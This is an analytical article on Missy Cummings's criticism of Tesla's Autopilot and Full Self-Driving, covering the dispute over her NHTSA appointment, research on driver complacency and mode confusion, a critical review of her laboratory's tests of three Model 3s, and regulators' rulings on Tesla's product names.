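# Missy Cummings's critique of Tesla Autopilot and Full Self-Driving

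## Who Missy Cummings is and why her impartiality is disputed

Missy Cummings is an American engineering professor and former Navy fighter pilot who studies how people work with automated machines. She is among the best-known critics of Tesla's driver-assistance systems, which steer, brake or accelerate while a human driver stays responsible for the car. She mainly argues that drivers are prone to stop supervising a system that needs constant supervision but drives well most of the time, and that the way Tesla has named and marketed its systems makes this worse. Drivers "see a car that's doing pretty good" and get "a false sense of security", she said in an interview that MPR News (2025) published. Fortune (2023) reported that she called the same problem "overtrusting the technology".

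Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, and many of the company's customers consider Cummings biased. That accusation needs a careful answer because some of the evidence for her claim comes from her own laboratory and her own reading of crash files.

### The systems and their names

SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5. At Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed at the same time, but a human must supervise it constantly. Both Tesla systems that Cummings criticises are Level 2. Autopilot, the more basic one, combines Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane, with cruise control that adapts the speed to the traffic ahead. Full Self-Driving (FSD) can also change lanes and make turns, and Tesla designed it for city streets as well as highways. Some owners now use FSD for nearly every trip, but TechSpot's *Some Tesla owners are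 using Full Self-Driving for 95% of their trips* (2026) points out that it is still a Level 2 system and that the driver is responsible for the car throughout.

The *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)* chapter of Tesla's owner's manual requires drivers to stay attentive and be ready to take over at all times. An earlier edition also required them to keep their hands on the wheel.

Tesla uses two kinds of driver monitoring to check that the driver complies. A torque sensor in the steering detects the small turning force of a hand resting on the wheel. It also responds to a weight hung on the rim, and it can't detect where the driver is looking. A camera in the cabin films the driver, and software estimates from the images whether the driver is watching the road. According to Tesla's release notes, which the news site Teslarati reproduced, the software relies on the camera alone only in certain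 circumstances and otherwise combines it with the torque sensor. If it detects inattention, it shows a warning, and the warnings escalate if the driver keeps looking away. Repeated lapses count as strikes, and enough strikes suspend access to FSD. One owner lost access for five days in October 2025, according to InsideEVs' *Tesla Revokes Man's Full Self-Driving For 5 Days*.

An operational design domain is the set of roads and conditions for which engineers designed a system. Autopilot's is limited-access highways, which have ramps and no cross traffic. EnergyCapital's *Looking under the hood* reports that safety advocates have long worried about Autopilot's use on other roads. Tesla could confine Autopilot to these highways by geofencing, which uses location data to stop a driver from switching it on anywhere else. Cummings has argued for a limit of this kind.

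Tesla's products and their names have changed since the dispute about her began. In January 2026, Tesla discontinued Autopilot as a separate product in the United States and Canada and steered buyers towards an FSD subscription at $99 a month, according to Electrek, a news site that covers electric cars. In the United States, FSD is now called Full Self-Driving (Supervised). Tesla added "Supervised" after California's Department of Motor Vehicles accused it of misleading advertising. It has also stopped using the word "Autopilot" in its California marketing, according to the department's notice *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026). In Europe, the package is now called "Tesla Assisted Driving". Germany's transport ministry had called the old name misleading, according to *Tesla drops 'Full Self-Driving' name in Europe after Germany pushback* (Lambert, 2026).

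No private owner yet has a Tesla that drives without supervision. Tesla aims to offer this in the second quarter of 2027, but only in cars that join its geofenced Robotaxi fleet, according to *Tesla pushes unsupervised FSD to Q2 2027, and only inside Robotaxi zones* (Lambert, 2026). Cummings's objections to Autopilot now concern a product that North American buyers can no longer order on its own. Her general point about supervision applies to FSD at least as strongly, since a system that handles more of the trip leaves the driver with less to do. Tesla's promotion has not become more cautious. *Elon Musk says Tesla self-driving makes seniors safer* (Osmonbekov, 2026) contrasts a video Tesla posted in July 2026, of a 93-year-old woman who uses FSD to visit her family, with Tesla's own support page, which warns that no feature replaces an attentive driver.

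### From the Navy to the regulator

Cummings was one of the first women to fly fighters for the US Navy. In the three years that she flew, 36 people died in accidents, and Autoblog's *Elon Musk's worst nightmare* (2023) traces her interest in automation and its user interfaces to that period. She later became a professor at Duke University, where she directed the Humans and Autonomy Laboratory and published peer-reviewed work on how people use autonomous systems. Her research on robotic helicopters for the Navy led her to self-driving cars. In 2011, during that research, she concluded that the helicopters' sensors, which self-driving cars also use, were not good enough for traffic.

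In October 2021 she became senior adviser for safety at the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator that investigates vehicle defects and oversees recalls. It was a temporary assignment from Duke. She left in 2023, according to George Mason University, her current employer.

### The dispute of 2021

News of the appointment came out on October 19, 2021, two months after NHTSA had opened a defect investigation into Autopilot following a series of crashes into emergency vehicles. Musk wrote on Twitter that day, "Objectively, her track record is extremely biased against Tesla." He gave no reasons. McFarland (2021) reported for CNN, in *Tesla fan attacks on government's new safety advisor are 'calculated'*, that Cummings replied she would be "happy to sit down and talk with you anytime" and that Musk did not answer. Tesla itself responded more calmly. On an earnings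 call the next day, its vice president of engineering, Lars Moravy, said the company expected and embraced scrutiny.

A group calling itself Autopilot Users for Progress started a Change.org petition addressed to President Biden, NHTSA and others. It had close to 10,000 signatures by the afternoon of October 20, according to Bloomberg's *Tesla Concerned About NHTSA's Safety Pick* (2021), and more than 28,000 about a week after the appointment. The final count was above 35,000, according to Tesla North's *NHTSA Removes Safety Advisor 'Missy' Cummings from Tesla-Related Matters* (2022). Change.org then took the page down after Cummings's lawyers threatened to sue for defamation. The organisers wanted NHTSA to end the assignment or at least guard against a conflict of interest, according to the text in Torque News.

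Their most concrete complaint concerned Cummings's seat on the board of Veoneer, a Swedish supplier of car-safety equipment. The company announced on October 25 in *Resignation of Mary Louise Cummings from the Board of Directors* (2021) that she was resigning effective November 1.

Cummings received a lot of abuse, including death threats, and much of it was about her being a woman. Someone set up a Twitter account in her name, and Musk replied to one of its posts. When Twitter declined to remove the impersonator, she deleted her own account. INDY Week's *How Elon Musk and his trolls attacked a Duke professor on Twitter* dates the deletion to October 21. The threats continued by email. In early 2022 she published screenshots of them on LinkedIn to leave a record "in case anything happens to me", and she hired personal security.

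Jennifer Homendy chaired the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a separate federal body that investigates accidents. She called the campaign "a calculated attempt to distract" from safety questions. NHTSA nevertheless ordered Cummings to recuse herself from anything involving Tesla. The *Wall Street Journal* reported the order in January 2022, and the Department of Transportation confirmed it.

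### Testing the charge of bias

"Biased" covered several different accusations, and they do not all fare equally well.

Cummings had a real financial interest in Veoneer, owning 25,911 of its shares, according to Gilboy (2021) in *Why Elon Musk, Tesla Fans Are Freaking Out*. Veoneer developed lidar, a sensor that maps its surroundings with laser pulses and that Musk dismisses as unnecessary. The company's annual report listed Tesla as a possible competitor, according to Hetzner (2021) in *Tesla bulls—and Elon Musk, too—are in open revolt*. Tesla's supporters exaggerated one part of the case. Drive Tesla Canada's *NHTSA Safety Advisor Dr. Mary "Missy" Cummings ordered to recuse herself* says Veoneer paid her a salary of $400,000, but Tesla Oracle's *Tesla skeptic Missy Cummings is appointed as a senior NHTSA safety adviser*, which is no friendlier to her, cites securities filings that give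 that figure as the value of her stock. Leaving Veoneer's board did not by itself dispose of her shares, and a safety regulator should not employ an adviser who holds shares in a supplier that could gain from its decisions.

The dates suggest that the money did not shape her opinions. INDY Week traces her public criticism of Tesla back to at least 2017, and Veoneer became an independent listed company only in 2018. Her financial interest matters most for her statements about lidar. She told an interviewer in 2020 that a car without lidar worried her, and her interest is a reason to give that remark less weight, though most of the industry then agreed with her. It matters much less for her claim that drivers stop paying attention, because whether that is true doesn't depend on the car's sensors.

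Tesla's critics tend to pass over a related complaint, made in CleanTechnica's *President Biden's pick for an NHTSA safety advisor raises concerns* (2021), that she published on Autopilot while she was a Veoneer director. She had also agreed to testify for a family that was suing Tesla over a fatal crash, and the family had to replace her when she joined NHTSA, according to Bloomberg's *Tesla Autopilot Critic Who Took U.S. Job Out as Trial Witness* (2021). These ties are reasons to want to see her measurements in full, though they don't make the measurements wrong.

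Her posts were as hostile as her opponents said. In 2018 she wrote that "the only killer robot out there" was Musk's Tesla. In March 2020 she laughed at the idea of a Tesla robotaxi service that year and added that her student on the Autopilot project "should get hazardous duty pay". Asked about a contest between herself and Musk, she posted an animation of a woman punching a man off his chair. She apologised for it in 2022, calling it an "admittedly bad joke". Tesla could hardly regard a regulator's adviser who had written these things as impartial. But the hostility of the posts is poor evidence that her criticisms were wrong, and she was right about the robotaxis, since Tesla had no such service in 2020.

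The petitioners also called her a member of TSLAQ, a loose group of online Tesla critics that began among investors betting against the stock. INDY Week describes that charge as unproven. It seems to have rested largely on her use of a shared list of blocked accounts, as Electrek explained at the time, but using a list to avoid certain accounts does not establish that she was a member.

The strongest accusation against Cummings is that she had already made up her mind. By 2019 she was calling on the regulator to have Autopilot switched off, and two years later she joined that regulator in the middle of its Autopilot investigation. Recusal was the proper remedy, even if she was right about the cars. A writer at Electrek argued that the public should want critics of a technology to help regulate it. That is a fair defence of hiring her, but a weaker defence of letting her advise on a case whose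 outcome she had publicly demanded.

Cummings said that her conclusions came from driving several Teslas and from controlled experiments, but she wrote the "killer robot" post two years before she announced those experiments. She therefore probably began at least some of the testing firmly expecting a particular result, so readers have reason to look more closely at how her laboratory chose its test conditions and scored the outcomes.

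The Human Factors and Ergonomics Society called Cummings extremely well qualified in a published letter (HFES, 2021). So did a road-safety research consortium (CSCRS, 2021), though she had worked for it since 2016.

Cummings says she objects to a feature, not a company. "I think they are great cars. I am not anti-Tesla," she said in George Mason University's *From ChatGPT to Tesla's Autopilot*, an interview from early 2023. She had said much the same in 2020, before any dispute about NHTSA. In the George Mason interview, she distinguished safety features such as automatic emergency braking, which she said reduce crashes, from what she called convenience features, which steer and accelerate for the driver. She said no carmaker, including Tesla's rivals Ford and General Motors, should let drivers take their hands off the wheel, because hands-free driving "promotes you into complacency".

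Her conduct mostly matches such statements. In 2023 she published an estimate that the robotaxis of Waymo and Cruise crashed four to eight times as often as human drivers. Both companies used lidar, so the work is hard to explain as an attempt to promote Veoneer's technology or single out Tesla. She had left the Veoneer board by then, however, so the estimate is limited evidence about her earlier motives. Steven Shladover, a transport researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, criticized the estimate on grounds unrelated to Musk. He told Autoblog that she had assumed too low a crash rate for human drivers in San Francisco, while Cruise had assumed one that was too high. If Cummings has a bias, it looks more like a general distrust of automated driving than a grudge against one carmaker, and it would probably show in her choice of comparisons.

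### What a sceptic can check

Much of her case does not depend on her word. Anyone can compare Tesla's manuals with its advertisements. California DMV's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025) records the department's own finding, after a hearing before an administrative law judge, that the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" misled buyers. Before Cummings joined the government, the NTSB had investigated two fatal crashes involving Autopilot on roads for which Tesla had not designed it, and had asked the company to restrict the system's use outside its operational design domain.

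Other researchers can partly check what Cummings says about crash reports, because carmakers must file the reports with NHTSA and anyone can recount them. Cummings, whose job at the agency included studying the reports, said after she left that she saw "crash after crash after crash, predominantly Teslas". The remark is awkward given her recusal from Tesla matters while she worked there, but a recount would show whether it is true. A recount would not show how many miles each company's customers drove with the system on, and Tesla argues that the reporting rule makes its record look worse than it is. Cummings also makes a stronger claim, that people who crash in cars with these convenience features are statistically more likely to suffer serious injury or death. That claim rests on her own analysis, and its value depends on which crashes she compared.

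Readers can judge her laboratory's tests of three Tesla Model 3s on their published method, and another team could repeat them. Her conclusions depend most on her own judgement when she attributes a crash to the driver's state of mind. A crash report may record that the system was on and that the driver did not brake, but it seldom shows whether he had come to trust the car too much, had misunderstood what it was doing, or was looking at his phone.

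## Complacency, mode confusion and the names Tesla uses

Automation researchers use separate terms for the ways a driver can fail to supervise a car. Complacency is watching an automated system less closely because it usually works. Overtrust is the belief that a system can handle more than it can. Mode confusion is a mistaken belief about what the system is currently doing. One often leads to another, but each can occur alone. For example, a driver may be complacent without overtrusting Autopilot if he knows it can miss a parked fire engine but still looks at his phone because he has not encountered one in a year of commuting.

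### State, presentation and belief

*Evaluating the Reliability of Tesla Model 3 Driver Assist Functions* (Bauchwitz and Cummings, 2020), the report on the Duke tests, sets out a model of how mode confusion arises. A driver-assistance system's state is the configuration of all its components, such as steering, speed control, cameras and the sensor that detects hands on the wheel, and it depends on the inputs they receive. The driver can't see the state, so he infers it from what Bauchwitz and Cummings call its presentation, which includes the icons on the screen and the chimes. He is confused about the mode whenever his belief about the state differs from the actual state. Some presentations reveal the state less clearly than others, so even a careful driver can guess wrong.

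In an invented example, a driver is on a straight highway with Autopilot on. As he reaches for a bottle, he nudges the wheel hard enough to switch off the steering assistance, but the speed control stays on. The car chimes and an icon changes, but he misses both because the radio is loud and he is looking at the bottle. The car holds its speed and, on a straight road, more or less its lane, so he thinks it is still steering until the road bends a few seconds later.

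Now suppose another driver is on the same road with the steering assistance still working. She knows it is on and that she is supposed to supervise it, but it has handled this road every day for months, and she is reading a message. She is complacent but not confused, because she is right about which mode the car is in. A clearer icon might have saved the man with the bottle, who would have steered had he known he needed to, but it would not help her.

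The model also includes three levels of attention. At baseline, attention varies a little around its average, as when a driver changes the radio station or reads a billboard. Reduced attention is a prolonged period below baseline. Hypervigilance is a brief surge far above it, for example after a distracted driver almost runs off the road. Attention then returns to baseline and eventually dips below it.

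Bauchwitz and Cummings did not measure any of these levels. The same person drove in every test and pretended to be distracted, so the tests can show how a Tesla responds to an inattentive driver, but not how often real owners become inattentive or confused.

Mode confusion is therefore the least well supported of Cummings's charges. In a 2019 post that Gilboy quotes, she wrote that "autopilot easily causes mode confusion, is unreliable and unsafe" and that NHTSA should require Tesla to turn it off. She based this on having driven several Teslas. As a former fighter pilot who studies interfaces, she is a good judge of whether one is confusing, but her own drives can't show how many owners Autopilot confuses. A shutdown is a drastic remedy to base on those drives.

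The Duke report also applies the term "mode confusion" too broadly. Right after defining it, the report gives the example of Tesla drivers who misunderstood the release of Full Self-Driving, which it describes as only an enhanced version of Autopilot. A driver who thinks this option makes the car autonomous is overtrusting it, because the mistake is about what the car can do rather than which mode it is in. A better display would not correct that mistake.

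### From boredom to a late takeover

Cummings's main argument begins with boredom, because a driver who supervises a system that works has little to do. Bauchwitz and Cummings cite earlier research in which people with too little to do became bored and less alert. Sumwalt (2019) made a similar point in *Highly Automated Vehicles*, his testimony to a Senate committee as chairman of the NTSB. He said that drivers "are poor at monitoring automation" and do badly at tasks that require passive vigilance. Much of his testimony concerned an Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. The operator was in the driver's seat to monitor the car, but the NTSB found that her phone had distracted her throughout the trip. The agency listed Uber's failure to deal with "automation complacency" among the contributing factors, so the crash can be explained without a misleading product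 name.

The next premise is that attention falls as drivers get used to the system. The best independent evidence for it comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded research organisation, and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). In *Finding windows of opportunity*, Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2024) followed 14 drivers, 12 of them men, who had never used a system of this kind. Each had a 2020 Tesla Model 3 for a month, after half an hour of instruction in the parked car and an hour of training on the road. Cameras recorded the driver, the screen and the road ahead. Autopilot monitored attention only through force on the steering wheel, because Tesla did not yet use the cabin camera for this.

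When the sensor detected no hand, the car first showed a message and a flashing blue light. If the driver did not respond, the car added beeps, then slowed down and disabled Autopilot for the rest of the trip. Over 12,161 miles with Autopilot on, the researchers counted 3,858 of these alert sequences, and 98% ended at the silent first stage.

| | Week 1 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|
| First-stage alerts per 1,000 miles | 262 | 331 |
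| Escalated alerts per 1,000 miles | 4.2 | 1.5 |
| Lockouts, all drivers | 9 | 1 |
| Seconds from alert to a hand on the wheel | 2.77 | 2.81 |

The drivers were learning how much inattention the car allowed. Around first-stage alerts, the share of time they had no hand on the wheel was 33 percentage points higher in the fourth week than in the first. Glances away from the road and activities unrelated to driving each rose by 9 points. Drivers also took their hands off the wheel again about a second sooner after an alert ended. But they let far fewer alerts escalate, which Mueller and colleagues take as evidence that firm safeguards can improve behaviour.

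This is good evidence for the claim about complacency, with some limits. The researchers analysed only the alerts and the ten seconds on either side, so they can't say how attentive the drivers were over a whole trip. For about a third of the first-stage alerts, they had no usable record of where the driver was looking. One driver accounted for 12 of the 16 lockouts. The drivers were also still getting used to the car as well as the system. Their behaviour looks less like the dulled vigilance Cummings describes than like deliberate use of the gaps between warnings, although in both cases nobody is watching the road.

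Three drivers in the study also showed possible confusion by trying to switch Autopilot back on after a lockout, two of them within two seconds. The researchers suggest that such drivers may have missed the message or failed to understand it. However, these drivers knew that Autopilot was off. They wrongly thought it was available, which is less dangerous than thinking the car is steering when it isn't.

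Cummings concludes that an inattentive driver will take over late. Drivers whose hands were off the wheel took an average of 2.6 seconds to touch it after an alert began, and a car at 70 mph covers about 270 feet in that time. Their responses did not slow down over the month, which is weak evidence against her conclusion. But these drivers were responding to an alert, and a driver gets no alert if the system misses a hazard. Bauchwitz and Cummings cite one study in which attention did not necessarily recover when the automation switched off. Mueller and colleagues cite older research on ordinary driving, in which longer glances away from the road meant more crashes, and think the same is probably true here. The premise is plausible, but they did not measure it in their month of data.

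### Hands off the wheel

Cummings thinks hands-free driving makes the problem worse. In her interview with George Mason University, she complained that other carmakers were copying Tesla's decision to let people drive hands-free, and in 2023 she called the marketing of hands-free driving "a nightmare". Tesla has since dropped the hands-on-wheel rule from its FSD manual.

The IIHS data are weaker evidence than they seem for Cummings's view that keeping hands on the wheel helps keep the mind on the road. Alerts were less likely to escalate when drivers spent more time with both hands on the wheel. But the sensor detects the force that hands apply to the wheel, so this result would appear even if holding the wheel did nothing for attention. Contact with the wheel is also a poor sign of attention. In about half of the first-stage alerts that the researchers could code, the driver already had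 a hand on the wheel, and drivers sometimes silenced alerts with a knee. Her view may be right, but a study would have to compare hands-on and hands-free driving directly to establish it.

### Whether a disclaimer can correct a name

The last part of her argument is that Tesla's names and advertising lead people to expect too much. In *Self-driving cars might never be able to drive themselves*, Wood interviewed Cummings for the radio programme *Marketplace Tech* after police arrested a man who rode in the back seat of his moving Tesla. The man had already received one warning, and he said he would do it again because Musk knew what he was doing. Cummings said that the man was voicing what many people believe despite the warnings and the owner's manual, and that the belief was "likely based in" the names Autopilot and Full Self-Driving. His case is weak evidence that the names mislead ordinary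 buyers, because he was one reckless man and he professed faith in Musk.

Others share her suspicion of the names. Sumwalt told the senators that the name Autopilot could add to public confusion, as could Nissan's ProPilot and Volvo's Pilot Assist. Mueller and colleagues write that names and advertisements may lead some drivers to expect a car that drives itself. Both statements are cautious and concern overtrust. The drivers in the IIHS study had an hour and a half of training and then hundreds of reminders, and their attention still slipped. A more accurate name would probably have made little difference to them. It could matter more to an untrained buyer whose idea of the car comes from the advertising.

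In its defence, Tesla cites its manual, its on-screen warnings and the cabin camera. NPR's *Seniors embrace Tesla automated driving technology despite questions about safety* (2026) adds that the company always writes "FSD (Supervised)" in official communications. Tesla has also argued that the driver is responsible. When the NTSB asked it to confine Autopilot to suitable roads, it replied that such limits do not apply to a Level 2 system, because the driver decides where to use it.

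The warnings and the camera are the stronger part of this defence because they respond to what the driver is doing and carry a penalty, which the IIHS drivers changed their behaviour to avoid. A sentence in a manual doesn't put that pressure on drivers, and neither does the word "Supervised" in brackets if they have already decided from experience that the car can cope.

Another weakness of "Supervised" is that a buyer could easily take it for a formality that will soon expire. Tesla intends to drop the word once the car no longer needs a human supervisor, according to Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *„Assisted Driving“: Tesla benennt nach Kritik Assistenzsystem in Europa um*, a report from the German news agency dpa. Bryan Reimer, an MIT researcher who co-wrote the IIHS study, told NPR that "the name feels so real". That is an expert's impression. Confirming it would take an experiment in which similar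 people learned about the same system under different names and then said what they thought it could do.

### California and Europe

The California DMV found that Tesla's names misled buyers, which decided the question under advertising law. Tesla satisfied the department by changing its wording rather than the product, and it still uses the name "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)". The decision supports Cummings's view of what the names lead people to expect, but it does not establish that misled buyers then watched the road less.

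European regulators obtained a larger change in October 2026, when Tesla switched to the name "Tesla Assisted Driving". Germany had objected to the old name, which several regulators had called misleading, according to The News International's *Tesla renames 'full self-driving' to 'assisted driving' in Europe* (2026). Germany's transport ministry said Tesla itself had proposed the new name. The minister then backed EU-wide approval on terms that included holding the driver fully responsible and limiting how far the car may exceed the speed limit, Ostfriesen-Zeitung reports.

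Tesla had a commercial reason to agree to the new name. Eight EU countries already allowed the system, but a vote on approval for the whole bloc had slipped from October to December at the earliest, and the company had been urging owners to lobby their national regulators. The new name is therefore not an admission that the old one misled anybody, though it weakens any claim that Tesla needs the old name to sell the product.

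The change may also produce better evidence, since Tesla now sells similar software under an ambitious name in one market and a modest one in another. Any comparison would have to allow for stricter European rules. The Munich Eye's *Tesla renames driving software in Europe amid criticism* reports that the European system switches off when the cabin camera detects that the driver is becoming inattentive.

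### Selling FSD to older drivers

In the United States, Tesla spent much of 2026 promoting FSD to people whose driving is in decline. Osmonbekov reports that in March the company reposted a video of an 87-year-old woman trying out a Cybertruck pickup, with the comment that FSD "can give you back your freedom". Tesla's North American account endorsed another video, in which a 71-year-old Cybertruck owner says that his eyes are getting bad (Landymore, 2026, *Elderly People Who Can't Drive Safely Anymore Are Buying Teslas*). In September, Musk promoted a video of a 98-year-old man who admits that he does not watch the road while FSD is on (Lambert, 2026, *Musk promotes blatant Tesla FSD misuse as crash lawyers rejoice*). When the chief executive promotes such a video, it is hard to maintain that the bracketed "Supervised" corrects the impression created by the name Full Self-Driving.

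Cummings's argument about complacency concerns people who could supervise the car but stop doing so, whereas some older drivers may be unable to supervise it. Brian White, a lawyer who handles crash cases, told Osmonbekov that slow reactions, poor sight or a failing memory make someone "a poor backup for the software". Alexandra Mueller, who led the IIHS study, told NPR that drivers grow complacent and that an older one may then be unready or unable to take control in an emergency.

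There is also a serious case for Tesla's software. NPR's reporter rode with Joan Spalding, who is 89 and lives on a mountain road outside Denver. Before she had a Tesla, she had several minor collisions and then a serious crash during a left turn. She thinks the car drives more safely than she did, and she prays with a rosary in her free hands while it drives. For someone like her, the relevant comparison is with her own unaided driving, or with giving up the car and her independence, rather than with an alert driver of 40. Tesla claims that FSD is up to nine times safer than human driving, but Reimer told NPR that the company releases too little data for outsiders to check. Even a sound average for all users would not show whether FSD makes drivers in their eighties safer, because they may be worse than most both at driving unaided and at catching the software's mistakes.

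## The Duke tests of three Tesla Model 3s

A driver can supervise a flawed system more safely if it fails the same way every time, because the driver learns where to take over. In March 2020, Bauchwitz and Cummings tested whether three 2018 Tesla Model 3s behaved consistently, both from car to car and from one trial to the next. They rented the cars from private owners in North Carolina and put each through four tests, one on a public highway and three on a closed track. Tesla has since replaced the software, so the results can't show how its cars drive today.

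They write that certification does not account for differences between individual cars of the same model. None of the American, European or South Korean test procedures they reviewed specified how testers should choose cars. That is a serious gap if the cars are not identical. If one car in ten has a dangerous fault, a tester who tries one car has a 90% chance of missing the fault, and a tester who tries three has a 73% chance.

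The same person drove every run, in daylight, and reset the car before each one by parking, getting out and locking it. Cameras filmed the road, the driver and the screen, and the researchers scored the video by hand. They mention no independent scorer, but most outcomes, such as a car heading for a row of cones, required little judgement.

| | Car 1 | Car 2 | Car 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway: alert cycles that ended in unsafe driving | 0 of 62 | 7 of 23 | 0 of 64 |
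| Lane shift: runs in which the car failed to avoid the cones | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Lane shift: runs without an alert | 4 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Lane departure: runs with no alert or steering help | 3 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 5 of 8 |
| Curve: runs that ended in a safe stop | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

### The highway

Each car made ten runs along 5.2 miles of Interstate 540 with Autopilot set to 70 mph. The driver took his hands off the wheel, waited for the alert, turned the wheel slightly as instructed, and let go again. Bauchwitz and Cummings call each round an alert cycle.

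Car 2 swung from side to side in its lane almost as soon as the driver switched Autopilot on, and it repeatedly hit the rumble strips. After a failure, he left Autopilot off for the rest of the run, so Car 2 completed few cycles. Seven of its ten runs therefore included a failure, which is a worse record than 7 of 23.

In five other cycles, across all three cars, Autopilot handed back control after the driver had responded to an alert. The researchers count these as unsafe too, because a distracted driver might miss the two chimes. The driver may have caused some of these handovers, since turning the wheel firmly enough switches off the automated steering.

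The alerts came after about 32 seconds without hands on the wheel, long enough for a car at 70 mph to travel six-tenths of a mile. Tesla's specification implied about 25 seconds. All three cars were late by a similar amount, so the delay looks more like a setting than a fault. Bauchwitz and Cummings took the specification from an NTSB report on a March 2018 crash, and Tesla could have lengthened the interval in the following two years.

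The researchers compared the cars with a chi-squared test, which measures how far the counts differ from those expected if the cars were identical. They report a value of 52.7, but the value calculated from their counts is about 41.5. Either value would be very unlikely to arise by chance, but the test assumes that all cycles are independent, and cycles from one poorly performing car are not.

### Cones and a drifting car

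The lane-shift test imitated roadworks. The car drove at 25 mph with Autopilot on. A solid yellow line directed it from the right-hand lane into the middle one, although the old white lines were still visible. Seven traffic cones blocked the right-hand lane further on. Tesla did not design Autopilot for roadworks, so the researchers expected every car to alert its driver at once and steer clear.

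Cars 1 and 3 avoided the cones every time and Car 2 never did. The difference is clear without a statistical test, but the printed chi-squared of 130 is impossible. With 30 runs and two outcomes, the value can't exceed 30, which is what these counts give.

No alert sounded in 14 of the 30 runs (47%). In seven of those runs, Car 1 or Car 3 steered around the cones by itself. The other seven, all with Car 2, were dangerous because the car neither avoided the cones nor warned its driver. The cars did not differ significantly in how often they gave an alert.

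Autopilot was off in the lane-departure test, so it tested an emergency aid rather than the system that drivers are supposed to supervise. With cruise control holding 35 mph, the driver nudged the wheel to make the car drift towards the right-hand edge of the track. All three cars had a feature switched on that should have steered them back. In 14 of the 28 valid runs, the car gave neither an alert nor steering help. Bauchwitz and Cummings conclude that half the runs would probably have ended in a crash if the driver had really been distracted.

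That conclusion depends on the driver nudging the wheel by hand. The target was 3 to 5 degrees, but the measured angles ranged from 0.7 to 7.9. The researchers found no link between the angle and the outcome, though 28 runs are too few to rule one out. The paper's text and appendix also give different counts. The text reports steering help in 21% of runs and an alert alone in 30%, which means six and eight runs, while the appendix lists seven of each. The printed chi-squared value matches the text, so the mistake is probably in the appendix. It does not affect the count of 14 runs with neither response.

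### Two curves without lane lines

In the last test, the driver turned on Autopilot at 35 mph shortly before the lane markings ended and then ignored every alert. Two sharp curves of about 120 and 190 degrees followed. Autopilot kept control and brought the car to a safe stop in all 30 runs. Once the alerts had begun, they closely followed Tesla's schedule, with the second about 10 seconds after the first and the last 5 seconds later. The only exception was one run in which Car 2 skipped a stage.

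The first alerts fell into three clusters, centred about 121, 673 and 1,248 feet into the curve. At 35 mph, a car reaches those points after roughly 2, 13 and 24 seconds. Bauchwitz and Cummings give the longest time as 26 seconds in one passage and nearly 30 in another. They also put the middle cluster at 637 feet in the text and 673 in the appendix. Only 673 matches the averages for the individual cars, so 637 is a transposition error. Their chi-squared for this test should be 21.0 rather than 22.4, which again does not materially change the result.

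According to the specification they cite, the first alert should come within 0.4 seconds of the lane markings disappearing, but no car met that limit. A late alert is not clearly a failure if the car is still steering correctly, though, and these cars evidently followed something other than lane lines, perhaps the edge of the pavement. Car 2's inconsistency is more troubling. On the same track at the same speed, five of its first alerts came in the nearest cluster and five in the farthest. A driver who had seen the early alerts would have had no reason to expect the late ones.

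The researchers suspected that light affected the timing of the alerts. The sky was brighter in the runs with early alerts, but the link narrowly missed their threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.06). Their camera also adjusted its exposure automatically, which hid part of the variation they were trying to measure.

### Software, hardware and a sample of three

Bauchwitz and Cummings acknowledge that the cars were not identical. Car 2 had all-wheel drive and Tesla's newer "full self-driving" computer, while the other two had two-wheel drive and the standard Autopilot hardware. According to the paper's text, Car 3 used one software version throughout, Car 1 used that version on the track and a later one on the highway, and Car 2 used the newest version in every test. The appendix has muddled labels and seems to assign the versions differently, so readers can't be sure which software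 produced which result.

Car 2's owner said he had seen similar behaviour under earlier software during the first hour or two after fast charging, and it gradually wore off. The team had charged the car just before the highway runs and about an hour before the track runs. Its driving on the highway seemed to improve slightly as the runs went on. Charging, the newer computer, the new software or a defect in that car could explain the behaviour, and the tests cannot distinguish between them.

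The tests also cannot give a failure rate for Tesla's fleet. Percentages such as the 47% of lane-shift runs without an alert describe only these cars on the days they were tested, and Car 2's ten runs are all observations of a single car. If the three cars were a random sample, finding one bad car among them would be consistent with anything from under 1% to about 91% of the fleet being bad, at 95% confidence.

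Three cars that a buyer would have regarded as the same model behaved differently, and the difference was dangerous on the highway and at the cones. This is the finding the researchers set out to test, and it is the one that holds up. The variation within each car is even stronger evidence, because hardware differences cannot explain why one car gave an alert in some lane-shift runs and not in others.

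Further work has supported this, though it came from the same laboratory. *ADAS Vision Risk Assessment* (Cummings, Bauchwitz and Kang, 2022) tested three cars each of two unnamed models. On a track, an inflatable pedestrian crossed in front of each car, timed to just clear its path even if the car did not brake. The first model never detected the figure in 120 runs. The second detected it in 99% of 123 runs, but one of its three cars typically did so about 100 feet later than the other two and braked in only about 60% of its runs. In three runs a car of this model accelerated with the figure ahead, though none hit it. The researchers raised the possibility of badly calibrated cameras, which could explain why identical cars behaved differently. *Driver Alerting in ADAS-Equipped Cars* (Cummings and Bauchwitz, 2023) also reported inconsistent alerts between cars of the same model in highway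 driving.

### Updates over the air

Tesla can update a car's software wirelessly, without a workshop visit. The three Model 3s ran three software versions between them over 11 days of testing. Car 2 had received its latest update the evening before its tests began, and its owner had not yet used Autopilot with that version.

Bauchwitz and Cummings argue that carmakers should not update safety-critical functions the way phone companies update apps. They write that frequent small releases probably cause significant problems in such systems, and that no regulator had formally studied the practice. Their experiment does not establish that updates cause faults, because they did not run the same car through the same test before and after an update. The owner's account of earlier trouble also makes it less likely that the latest update caused Car 2's behaviour.

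The argument is a good reason to repeat safety tests after an important update, but not to stop updating cars. A result obtained with one software version may not hold for the next, and the regulator may not learn what changed. However, wireless updates also let a carmaker repair a dangerous fault in thousands of cars within days, a benefit that Bauchwitz and Cummings do not weigh.

### The journal version and its critics

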